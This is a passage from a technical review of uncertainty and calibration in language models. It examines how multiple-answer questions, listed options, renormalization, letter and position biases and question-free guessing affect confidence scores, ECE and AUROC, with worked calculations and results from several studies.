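Consistency, or agreement among samples, held up better than first-token entropy on questions with several correct answers. Two runs may not agree at all if each names only one judge, but they agree completely if both list Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden. For world knowledge, the average AUROC of consistency over five models was 0.81 on single-answer questions and 0.79 on MAQA. The AUROC of first-token entropy fell from 0.75 to 0.68 over a partly different set of models.

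Yang and colleagues conclude that consistency works even when questions have several answers, which seems to contradict Tomov and colleagues. But the two groups asked models for different things. When a model gives the whole list of answers, that list is the single right answer, so disagreement between lists is again a sign of missing knowledge. The change from single-answer to multiple-answer questions also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for Qwen 1.5 7B and rose from 0.76 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B. Some of that may come from the questions themselves, since the two types came from different question sets.

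The method is practical for a chatbot only when the list of correct answers is short, such as the judges of a talent show. If the question asks for desert animals, the model's list will vary between runs.

Yang and colleagues also compared MAQA with AmbigQA, where multiple answers come from different readings of the question. For Llama 3 8B, the AUROC of the top token probability fell from 0.82 on single-answer questions to 0.70 on multi-answer questions in MAQA, but only from 0.79 to 0.77 in AmbigQA. They attribute the smaller drop to the model usually picking one reading of an ambiguous question and answering that, much as models did with the underspecified questions in the triplets.

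### Information from elsewhere

Variation in a model's answers may not show whether the model is unsure or the question has several correct answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a classifier that predicts whether a question has more than one valid answer. One of its examples asks how many levels Pac-Man has, which could be 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Another asks how many lines a sonnet has, and the only answer is 14. Varied answers are therefore a stronger sign of error on the sonnet question than on the Pac-Man question.

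Combining the uncertainty scores still didn't separate the two kinds of question, and the classifier improved error prediction on both. The improvement was largest on the NCQA dataset, where either answer to an ambiguous yes-or-no question counts as correct, so high entropy on those questions doesn't indicate an error.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measures how far other models disagree with the one being tested. When a model's own answers hardly varied, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones, even in the 5% of cases where its answers varied least. The difference shrank as the model's own answers became more varied, so this comparison is better at catching a mistake that one model repeats every time than at deciding whether varied answers are harmless.

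### Two correct options

Questions with several correct answers are usually open-ended, since most multiple-choice tests allow only one. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents WordNetMCQ, a multiple-choice dataset based on WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. A typical question asks which of four options is a type of debris: leg of lamb, sexton, shopper or slack. The answer is slack, which means small pieces of coal. One version of the dataset has one correct option per question, and the other has two.

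When a question has two correct options, a model that knows both might give each letter a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69. A model split evenly between one correct option and one wrong one would have the same entropy. Listing the options shows the whole distribution but not the reason for its spread. Adding the probabilities of the two correct letters would distinguish the cases, but this requires the answer key.

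Chung and colleagues gradually induce uncertainty through the ten solved examples that precede each question in the prompt. The question itself always has two correct options, while the examples mix one-answer and two-answer questions. If most of the examples have one answer, the model tends to pick a single letter and so has to choose between the two correct options. They test five shares of one-answer examples, from 0% to 100%.

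A score that responds to this kind of uncertainty should change steadily with the mixture. The table gives the rank correlation between the score and the mixture for three sizes of Llama 2. Higher is better.

| Score | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | 0.514 | 0.426 | 0.208 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.277 | −0.248 | −0.301 |
| Self-function vectors | 0.640 | 0.435 | 0.292 |

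Plain entropy moves in the expected direction, but semantic entropy moves in the opposite direction. Chung and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Part of the reason may be that semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, and single-letter answers carry little meaning to group by.

The last row shows their own method. It collects the activations of the twenty or so attention heads that matter most for picking up the task from the examples. It then adds these activations back into the model partway through and takes the entropy of the resulting prediction as aleatoric uncertainty. This method is clearly better than plain entropy for the smallest model but only slightly better for the 13B one.

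They used two further manipulations as controls. Randomly changing the labels of the solved examples should also raise aleatoric uncertainty, and for the 70B model the correlation was 0.734 for plain entropy and 0.798 for their method. Rewording the question and inserting stray symbols should instead raise epistemic uncertainty, so these changes should not affect a purely aleatoric score. For the same model, the correlation was 0.081 for plain entropy and 0.026 for their method. Both correlations are small, so this control does little to distinguish the two methods.

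The design of the two-option test may help explain the weak correlations for the 70B model. Mixing one-answer and two-answer examples makes it unclear both which letter to give and how many, and doubt about how many is closer to input ambiguity. A cleaner test would tell the model to give exactly one letter and vary only whether one or two of the four options are correct.

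## How a list of options changes the probabilities

A list of options rules out every other answer and shows what kind of answer it should be, such as a year or a full name. It also replaces the probability of a phrase with that of a letter.

A model that knows nothing can still pick the right option. Suppose it knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at random among $K$ options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

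$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{K},$$

so a model that knows 30% of the answers gets 47.5% on a four-option test. Confidence has a floor too. The probabilities of the $K$ options sum to one, so the largest can't be below $1/K$. A model that gives 0.25 to each of four options and is right a quarter of the time is perfectly calibrated. Without the list, a calibrated model that knew equally little would have a confidence near zero.

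Having the model answer with a letter instead of a phrase also affects how well its probabilities indicate correctness. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats on MMLU with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Letter probabilities generally separated right answers from wrong ones better in more capable models. Perplexity, a length-normalized score for written answers, was mostly uninformative and did not improve with model capability. A written answer can score poorly just because its wording is unusual, a problem that letters avoid.

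### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the right answer to an open-ended question a probability of 0.30, with all its paraphrases combined. Three wrong answers have 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and everything else has 0.50 in total. A test writer then lists the right answer and those three wrong ones. If the model only drops the unlisted answers and rescales the rest, a step called renormalization, its confidence in the right answer becomes

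$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.10+0.06+0.04}=0.60.$$

The model's confidence has doubled, though the list adds only the information that the answer is one of these four options. If the list always includes the right answer, that information is accurate, so accuracy can rise along with confidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) tested how far accuracy rises by asking questions with and without options.

The confidence depends only on the ratios between the listed answers' probabilities. Probabilities of 0.030, 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004 would also give a confidence of 0.60, although a model with these probabilities would rarely produce the right answer without the list.

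The choice of distractors can determine whether the model answers correctly. Suppose 0.35 of the unlisted 0.50 belongs to one wrong answer, perhaps a popular misconception. This is the model's most likely answer in the open-ended format. If the test writer leaves it out, the model picks the right option with a confidence of 0.60. If the writer lists it in place of the weakest distractor, the model picks the misconception, which gets 0.43 while the right answer gets 0.37.

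Options that mean the same thing are harder to handle. Kapoor and colleagues imagine adding a synonym of an existing option to a test, and expect a sensible model to give the two equal probability, which lowers the probability of each. If the synonym repeats the right answer in the example, the model's 0.60 splits into 0.30 and 0.30, although its confidence in the underlying fact hasn't changed. If the synonym repeats the 0.10 distractor, the right answer would stay at 0.60 if the model split the distractor's share between the two wordings, but would fall to 0.50 if the model treated the synonym as a separate answer, as likely as the original.

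### Do models only rescale?

Renormalization is a hypothesis about how models behave, and it may be false. In the theory of choice it is known as Luce's choice axiom, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) gives as

$$p_S(i)=\frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k\in S}p_T(k)},$$

where $T$ is a set of options, $S$ is a smaller set within it, and $p_S(i)$ is the probability of choosing option $i$ from $S$. The axiom implies that other options never change the odds between two given ones. In the example, the right answer must stay three times as likely as the strongest of the original distractors, whatever else is on the list.

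*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly 300,000 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. The tasks were to classify customer requests by intent and news stories by topic. For each text, the researchers took the right label and the strongest wrong label, added a third option, and measured the change in the log-odds between the first two. They also tested two small open models on the cases where both labels had at least some support.

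| Model | How it handles the options | Typical shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | Scores each one separately | 0.01–0.03 |
| Jev | Receives the whole list | 0.20–0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | Sees them all in the prompt | 0.70–1.10 |

A shift of 0.20 changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, and a shift of 1.10 by a factor of 3. For Jev, even an off-topic option with almost no probability of its own moved the odds by more than random variation between runs could explain. Renormalization therefore describes quite well a model that scores options separately, but not one that reads them together, as models do in most multiple-choice tests. The Qwen model got only 55% of these cases right when it had two options, so some of its instability may come from being bad at the task. The experiment also compares one list with another, so it can't show what happens when a list is added to an open-ended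 question.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label gave a result between the two cases in the synonym example. Jev's average probability for the right label fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, so Jev mostly treated the paraphrase as a repeat of the wrong label. Treating it as a separate answer would have lowered the average to about 0.49. But Jev did not treat the two wordings as interchangeable, since the paraphrase received only a third of the probability that the two wrong labels shared, rather than half.

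Changing the list of options shifts other models' probabilities much more. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) test a small decision model, Laya-421M, on a bank customer's question about a credit card's interest rate. The model assigned a probability of 0.911 to the right category and 0.030 to the category for finding a cash machine. After they added five paraphrases of the cash-machine category, the probability of the right category fell to 0.169, and the six cash-machine options together received 0.817.

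Renormalization accounts for only a small part of this. If the model's underlying scores stay fixed, adding $m$ copies of an option with probability $q$ lowers another option's probability from $p$ to

$$\frac{p}{1+mq},$$

which here is 0.79. The rest of the fall must come from changes in the scores themselves. Ahmmed and Tuhin trace these changes to the way Laya processes all the options together, which lets near-duplicates raise each other's scores. Over 100 questions, five paraphrases reduced its accuracy from 88% to 56%. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides every score by the same number, can't restore the lost accuracy because it leaves the options in the same order.

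As another check, suppose "none of the above" replaces the weakest distractor in the worked example. Taken literally, it covers that distractor and every unlisted answer, so it should get a probability of 0.54, more than the right answer's 0.30. A model that applied its open-ended probabilities this way would choose "none of the above" far too often.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was biased against the new option, and both accuracy and calibration became much worse. Showing it twenty solved examples instead of five didn't help. The model seems to have compared the concrete answers with each other without evaluating whether any of them was good enough. Those models date from 2022, and newer ones may handle the option better.

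### Uncertainty about how to respond

A model can be sure of the answer and still give every letter a low probability, because it might start its reply with "The answer is" or "Let's think". He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separate the two kinds of doubt. If $F$ is the format of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, then

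$$p(y\mid x)=\underbrace{p(y\mid x,F)}_{\text{answer}}\;\underbrace{p(F\mid x)}_{\text{format}}.$$

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of starting its answer with an option letter and, when it does, a 90% chance of choosing B. The raw probability of B is then 0.18. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to one recovers the 0.90. A researcher who skips that step would mistake the low probability of starting with a letter for uncertainty about the answer.

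He et al. found that the original Llama and Llama 2 base models, which had learned only to predict text, rarely began their answers with a letter and looked underconfident when the prompt had no solved examples. Adding five examples showed the models the expected format and sharply reduced their calibration error. This helps explain why Kadavath et al. had earlier found that their base models were best calibrated when the models were large, the options had letters and the prompt included solved examples.

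Models trained further to follow instructions and please human raters, such as Vicuna and the chat versions of Llama 2, readily answered with a letter but were overconfident, with or without solved examples. To find out why, He and colleagues trained a base model on the trivial task of picking the option that contained a given word. When they trained it only to begin its answer in the right format, its calibration on MMLU was about as good as with solved examples. When they trained it to choose the right letter, it became overconfident on MMLU, even though the task taught it none of the facts that MMLU tests.

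Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the overconfidence of their own chat-trained model by dividing its scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. Guande He and colleagues found this a strong baseline for Llama 2 Chat 70B, but the best divisor varied considerably between tasks. They got better results by fitting the divisor for each task so that the chat model's probabilities were close to those of its base model. Users of commercial models seldom have access to a base version, so this method is mostly useful for open models.

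Reasoning before answering is another change since 2022. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that asking models to reason step by step worsened calibration on these tests by increasing the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. The evidence for good calibration on lettered options is therefore strongest for large base models that answer immediately, which is not how most people now use language models.

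### Preferences for letters and positions

Some of the probability a model gives a letter can be unrelated to the answer beside it. Suppose a model would give the right answer 0.60 and the three distractors 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, but it also doubles the weight of whichever option is labeled A. After rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1, its confidence in the right answer is 0.75 if that answer is labeled A, but 0.50 if the strongest distractor is.

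*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) finds that models' bias toward certain options comes mainly from a preference for particular letters and only partly from a preference for particular positions in the list. Its method, PriDe, estimates the preference for each letter and removes it from the prediction. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares letter probabilities with the answers models write out, and argues that instruction-trained models are more robust than those probabilities suggest.

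Position bias is smaller in the strongest models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in five languages and found strong bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were much less affected.

Bias in the test can also hide bias in the model. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write multiple-choice questions, they seldom put the right answer at D. A model that tends to avoid D would score higher on such a test than it should. Shuffling the options would remove that advantage, and averaging a model's probabilities over several orders reduces the bias in its confidence. Neither step makes the probabilities independent of which options are listed. *Prism-1* (2026) points out that even methods that guarantee the same result in every order can violate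 Luce's axiom, because they read the decision from tokens that can attend to all the options.

### Answering without the question

A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the questions from three popular tests and showed four models only the options. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model did significantly better than it would have by always picking the letter that was most often correct. Llama 2 70B chose the right ending for 58.5% of the items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per item.

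One obvious explanation was that the models had memorized the test. To check, the researchers restored the question but made all four options copies of the right answer, so that only a model that had memorized the correct letter could do well. Accuracy dropped to about the baseline. They then had the models judge each option alone. On two of the three tests, accuracy was lower than when the models saw all four options together, so the models must have gained something by comparing them.

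Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models and read the reasoning that some of them wrote. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, when it saw only the answer options. One ARC question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also shown only the options, picked the car engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

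Other strategies took more skill. Models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, or worked out the missing question. When they tried to guess an ARC question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time if they then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question isn't always a flaw in the test or the model. This is a fair point about ability, but these skills still raise confidence in a way that no open-ended question would allow.

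*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information the options contain by training a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the answer from them alone.

| Test | Random guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten to make guessing harder, with extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. Yet a model trained to answer without seeing the question did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, presumably because machine-written distractors are easy to recognize. Without that training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues caution that a model does not necessarily use these cues when it can see the question.

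In practice, the accuracy a model can get by guessing can therefore be well above $1/K$. A model that uses such cues may be well calibrated on the test, because the cues raise both its accuracy and its confidence, but the same confidence would be too high for its answer to the question without the options.

### More options

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) varied the number of options using BEAR, a collection of facts written as statements. For each fact, the researchers completed a sentence such as "Balach Marri died in ..." with each candidate country, computed the probability of every full sentence, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. Because the model never sees the list, adding options can change its confidence only through this rescaling.

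One experiment used relations with 60 possible answers and sampled smaller sets of options from them. Confidence and accuracy both fell as the number of options grew. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as Qwen3.5-0.8B, confidence fell faster than accuracy. These models were already overconfident, so their calibration error shrank. Confidence may have fallen faster partly because a new distractor always takes some probability from the existing options, but lowers accuracy only if it outscores the right answer.

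The effect was weaker in larger models. With the first few extra options, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so its calibration got worse. Calibration error leveled off after 15 to 20 options, and adding more did not improve calibration further in the larger models that generate text.

Results on a second dataset, FACTOR, suggest that the number of options matters more than the choice of test. Models had much higher calibration error on FACTOR's four-option questions than on BEAR as a whole. But when Kissling and colleagues cut BEAR to five options per question, models with similar accuracy had similar errors on both datasets. For example, GPT-2 Large answered 49.0% of the BEAR questions correctly, with an error of 0.33, and OPT 6.7B answered 49.3% of the FACTOR questions correctly, with an error of 0.32.

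Comparing calibration between a four-option test and a ten-option test therefore partly means comparing list lengths. But the leveling-off at 15 to 20 options may not hold for tests that show the model the list. In Rajput and colleagues' experiment, the odds between Jev's two main labels kept drifting as the list grew, all the way to 255 options. Kissling and colleagues also doubt that their error values would apply in practical settings, where there is usually no list of options to rescale the probabilities over.

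### Distractors written by the model

When a question is open-ended, the model can write its own list of possible answers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses such lists to correct overconfidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suspect that a model tends to accept any claim about subjects on which it has little information. For example, it might report 60% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and 60% again when asked about 1990.

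Their method, DINCo, has the model propose alternatives to its answer $c_0$ and judge each one in a separate prompt. If $f(c)$ is the model's confidence in claim $c$, the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\beta},\qquad \beta=\max\Bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c}w(c)\,f(c)\Bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the alternatives. With only the two birth years, $\beta$ is 1.2 and the confidence in 1980 falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

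The weight $w(c)$ addresses the synonym problem. A small language model checks whether each alternative repeats another or is compatible with the original answer, and the method reduces that alternative's weight accordingly. For example, "born in the 1980s" should hardly count against "born in 1980". Without these weights, the calibration error of the corrected confidence for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

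Renormalizing over a test writer's list usually raises confidence, because the listed answers had a combined probability below one. DINCo also renormalizes, but it divides by at least one, so it can only lower confidence or leave it unchanged. This suits a list that may not contain the right answer.

The model must judge each claim separately, because if it saw all the candidates at once, it could make its percentages add up to 100 and hide the inconsistency that DINCo relies on. On TriviaQA, the total confidence tended to be higher for questions the model got wrong. Separate judgments are worse for choosing an answer, however. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option, the scores no longer depended on the list, but the highest-scoring option was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's ordinary choice.

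DINCo averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original answer. It doesn't use the separate judgments to choose the answer. The table compares DINCo with its components. "Uncorrected" is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct, a version of P(True).

| Method | Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
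|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Corrected confidence only | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCo | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

DINCo can improve discrimination as well as calibration because it divides the model's confidence by an amount that varies by question, lowering confidence most where the model would accept several conflicting answers. More sampling didn't match this on TriviaQA, where agreement among 100 samples was still worse than DINCo with five samples and five distractors.

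DINCo is less convincing when a provider reveals only text. In that setting, GPT-4.1 had to list the alternatives itself and state its confidence as a number. On SimpleQA, DINCo then had a better ECE than agreement among samples (0.161 against 0.220) but a worse AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). Plain agreement would be the better choice there for a user who mainly wants to know which answers to check.

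## The same questions asked with and without options

In a paired experiment, a model answers the same questions twice, once with a list of options and once without, so that only the format changes. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Prateek Chhikara ran such an experiment with nine models and three sets of factual questions.

One set was SimpleQA, 4,326 short questions that OpenAI collected to be hard for its own models. Each model first answered every question without options, then chose from the right answer and three generated distractors. OpenAI's GPT-4o did far better with the options.

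| GPT-4o on SimpleQA | Without options | With options |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 35.1% | 73.4% |
| ECE | 0.450 | 0.037 |

GPT-4o's accuracy more than doubled with options, a relative gain of 109%. The largest relative gain for any model on any of the three question sets was 460%, a 5.6-fold increase, so that model must have answered fewer than 18% of the questions correctly without options. Smaller models generally had the largest relative gains but remained badly calibrated even with options.

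Guessing explains only part of GPT-4o's gain. If it had kept the 35.1% it got right without options and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored 51.3%. To reach 73.4%, it had to get about 59% of the remaining questions right, more than the 50% expected from ruling out two distractors every time and guessing between the other two options. GPT-4o may have recognized many answers that it couldn't recall. The distractors may also have been easy to spot, as machine-written ones seem to be in MMLU-Pro.

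### Did the model's confidence change?

ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it can shrink when either one changes. The fall in GPT-4o's ECE from 0.450 to 0.037 therefore may not mean that the model became much better at judging its own answers. The calculation below, which Chhikara does not report, uses the published figures for a rough check of whether confidence or accuracy changed.

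Let $\bar c$ be a model's average confidence, $a$ its accuracy, and $w_m$ the share of answers in bin $m$. The average of the signed gaps over all bins is $\bar c-a$. ECE averages the same gaps without their signs, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another, and

$$|\bar c-a|=\Bigl|\sum_m w_m\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr|\le\mathrm{ECE}.$$

Average confidence therefore lies between $a-\mathrm{ECE}$ and $a+\mathrm{ECE}$. For GPT-4o, the upper limit is about 0.80 without options (0.351 + 0.450) and about 0.77 with them (0.734 + 0.037).

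If GPT-4o was overconfident in every bin in both formats, its average confidence equals the upper limit in each. Its confidence would then have fallen by only 0.03 while accuracy rose by 0.38, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE would come from the rise in accuracy.

The assumption about signs matters, so it is worth seeing how far it can bend. Without options, GPT-4o can't have been underconfident throughout, because its average confidence would have to be below zero. It could have been underconfident in some bins. If $U$ is the part of ECE that comes from those bins, then

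$$\bar c=a+\mathrm{ECE}-2U.$$

The options could have raised average confidence by as much as 0.10 only if $U$ was at least 0.065 without options. That would happen if, for example, GPT-4o understated its accuracy by a third on one answer in five. This seems unlikely for a model that was wrong on two-thirds of the questions and had such a large calibration error.

With options, ECE is so small that average confidence must be between 0.70 and 0.77, whether GPT-4o was overconfident or underconfident. If it was overconfident at every confidence level without options, its average confidence fell by between 0.03 and 0.10 when the options were removed.

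*Self-Ensemble* describes models with many options as underconfident in their right answers and overconfident in their wrong ones. We can infer little about the signs here from that pattern, because it comes from looking at right and wrong answers separately. A perfectly calibrated model that states 0.8 confidence in each answer will look underconfident on the 80% it gets right.

### Questions the model declined to answer

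Chhikara reports how often each model did not attempt a question, but doesn't explain in the description of the metrics how those questions are counted in the calibration error. Their treatment could change the estimate of 0.80.

Suppose GPT-4o declined one question in ten without options but answered every question with options. If accuracy covers all the questions but ECE covers only the attempted ones, accuracy on the attempted questions was 0.39, and average confidence on them could have been as high as 0.84. If declined questions instead count as wrong answers with zero confidence, average confidence on the attempted ones could have been 0.89.

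In that case, GPT-4o's confidence in the answers it gave would have fallen by more than 0.03 when the options were added, perhaps by 0.12, but it would still have changed much less than accuracy did. A much higher rate of declined questions would weaken the argument, because the average over all questions would mix two very different kinds of response.

### How accuracy alone can move ECE

The effect is easiest to see with a model whose stated confidence is 80% for every answer. Its calibration error is the absolute difference between 80% and its accuracy.

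| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 73% | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The first two rows are close to GPT-4o's results on SimpleQA, although this model's confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all. GPT-4o's confidence probably distinguishes them better, but ECE doesn't measure this.

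In the same experiment, options worsened the calibration of GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA, a much easier set. The last two rows suggest a possible reason. When a model already answers most questions correctly, options can raise its accuracy above its stated confidence. However, ECE would also increase if confidence rose more than accuracy. Either way, options improve calibration on hard questions but can worsen it on easy ones.

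The lower ECE benefits someone who uses only the multiple-choice version, because answers given with 75% confidence are then right about 75% of the time. But it can mislead a developer who measures calibration with options and relies on the result for a chatbot that has none. A model that states about 77% confidence on average and is right 73% of the time in the test may state similar confidence in the chatbot and be right 35% of the time.

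Average stated confidence apparently didn't rise much when the options were shown, although renormalization should raise confidence in the right answer. These are consistent because the model states its confidence as text and may not base it on the renormalized probabilities. Stated confidence is also so high without the options that it has little room to rise.

A better test would track individual questions. Of the questions GPT-4o got wrong without options, it answered some correctly when given the list and still missed others. If its confidence reflects whether the list helped, that confidence should rise more on the first group than on the second. If it states about 0.80 regardless, the two groups will look the same. Comparing AUROC between formats would be a cruder check, since AUROC doesn't improve just because a model's average accuracy has moved closer to its average confidence.

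### A result in the opposite direction

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared formats in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, was worse calibrated when given options. They used CARE-MI, a Chinese benchmark on maternity and infant care that has each question in three formats. The model's ECE was 0.426 with four options, 0.304 when it wrote a one-sentence answer, and 0.276 when it judged a statement true or false.

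Accuracy doesn't explain this. On 100 of the questions, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and the open model ChatGLM-6B were all more accurate with options than without. If their confidence had been too high and the same in both formats, their calibration error should have been lower with options. The difference may come from Li and colleagues measuring confidence with token scores rather than stated percentages.

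They put each question to the model repeatedly and collected up to four distinct answers $A_1,\dots,A_W$. If $\bar\ell(A_i)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in answer $A_i$, its confidence is

$$C(A_i)=\frac{e^{\bar\ell(A_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{W}e^{\bar\ell(A_j)}}.$$

If the model gives the same letter every time, that answer's confidence is 1 because there are no other distinct answers, even if the letter's own probability was 0.6. Written answers rarely repeat word for word, and if the model gives two equally likely wordings of the same answer, each gets 0.5. Li and colleagues added up the confidence of multiple-choice responses that chose the same option, but they judged each distinct written answer separately, with its own confidence. The measure therefore tends to give higher confidence to multiple-choice answers than to written ones, even when the model knows the answer equally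 well in both formats.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the right answer always came last in the experiments that varied the number of options. In a related test with the right answer fixed at D, GPT-3.5-turbo answered only 20.3% of the CARE-MI questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. Some of its calibration error with options could therefore come from position bias.

The other choice is the number of bins. Li and colleagues used 100 bins, and their CARE-MI sample had 344 questions. If the answers were spread evenly, each bin would hold three or four. With three answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 50%, even perfectly calibrated confidences would differ from the observed accuracy by an average of 0.25 by chance. The real answers were probably bunched in fewer bins, which reduces the problem, but an ECE of 0.3 or 0.4 computed this way may contain a good deal of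 noise.

Chhikara's result therefore deserves more weight, at least on hard factual questions. The CARE-MI result is still a useful warning that pairing the questions isn't enough, and that the confidence score also has to work the same way in both formats.

These objections apply less to the accuracy data from CARE-MI. The models answered many questions correctly with options but incorrectly without them, and for GPT-4 the correlation between success in the two formats was only 0.39. The two formats seem to test partly different abilities.

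### Exam questions without their options

Chhikara added options to questions that people had written to stand alone. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues instead removed the options from MMLU. The model writes its own answer, and a stronger language model checks whether the answer matches the correct option. They compared this automatic grading with human grading and found it a good substitute.

Removing options can change a question more than adding them does. An exam question that asks "Which of the following statements is true?" has no clear answer without the statements. A model's errors on such a question reflect missing information in the prompt as much as gaps in the model's knowledge, so open-ended MMLU may contain some input ambiguity that the multiple-choice version doesn't.

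Letter probabilities predicted correctness well on the original multiple-choice questions, but perplexity mostly failed to predict it on the open-ended versions. P(True) and verbalized confidence, which ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, were poorly calibrated on open-ended MMLU for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Calibration didn't improve as the models became more accurate, and AUROC improved only a little.

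Kapoor and colleagues then trained models to predict whether their own answers were right, using about 20,000 graded examples. When the questions had options, a small network using the model's existing internal features was enough to beat the untrained methods, but without options, good performance required changing the model itself. Information about whether an answer is right may be harder to extract when the model writes it freely.

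Their training also shows that calibration can improve with little change in discrimination. Adding a penalty that kept the trained model's predictions close to the original model's cut ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Almost all of the improvement was in the scale of the scores rather than their order.

### Seeing the options but writing at length

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave models 1,810 medical questions with four options each. The models wrote a long answer to each question, including the chosen letter in square brackets, rather than replying with only a letter.

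For most of the ten open models in the main comparison, neither the average token probability of these answers nor the probability of the whole answer was both well calibrated and good at separating right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense because both scores cover every word of the explanation, while only the letter determines whether the answer is right.

The same models did well with a version of semantic entropy. Testoni and Calixto sampled ten answers per question, shuffling the options each time to limit position bias, and grouped the answers by the option selected. Having options makes the answers easy to group, but the method still requires generating ten long answers for each question.

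Together with the MMLU results, this suggests that token scores work well in ordinary multiple choice mainly because the answer is one token long, and that showing the options isn't enough by itself. The evidence is indirect because the two studies use different questions and mostly different models. A full test would add two conditions to the medical questions, one with letter-only answers and one without options.

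### Asking about the question or about the answer

The format may also affect which quantity a model can report well. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted five models to state either their uncertainty about the whole question or their confidence in their specific answer. Averaged over the benchmarks of each type, stated uncertainty had lower ECE on open-ended questions, while stated confidence had lower ECE and higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions.

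Zong and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers. In their view, an open-ended question has so many possible answers that a judgment about the whole question captures its difficulty better, whereas a short list lets a model eliminate options and become sure of one answer even if it finds the question hard. The explanation is reasonable, but their published individual results only partly support it. Each cell below gives the ECE of stated uncertainty, followed by the ECE of stated confidence.

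| Model | ComparisonQA (multiple choice) | StrategyQA (yes or no) | MATH-Perturb (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.089 / 0.036 | 0.079 / 0.103 | 0.521 / 0.526 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.224 / 0.195 | 0.283 / 0.226 | 0.587 / 0.609 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.331 / 0.326 | 0.247 / 0.261 | 0.473 / 0.480 |

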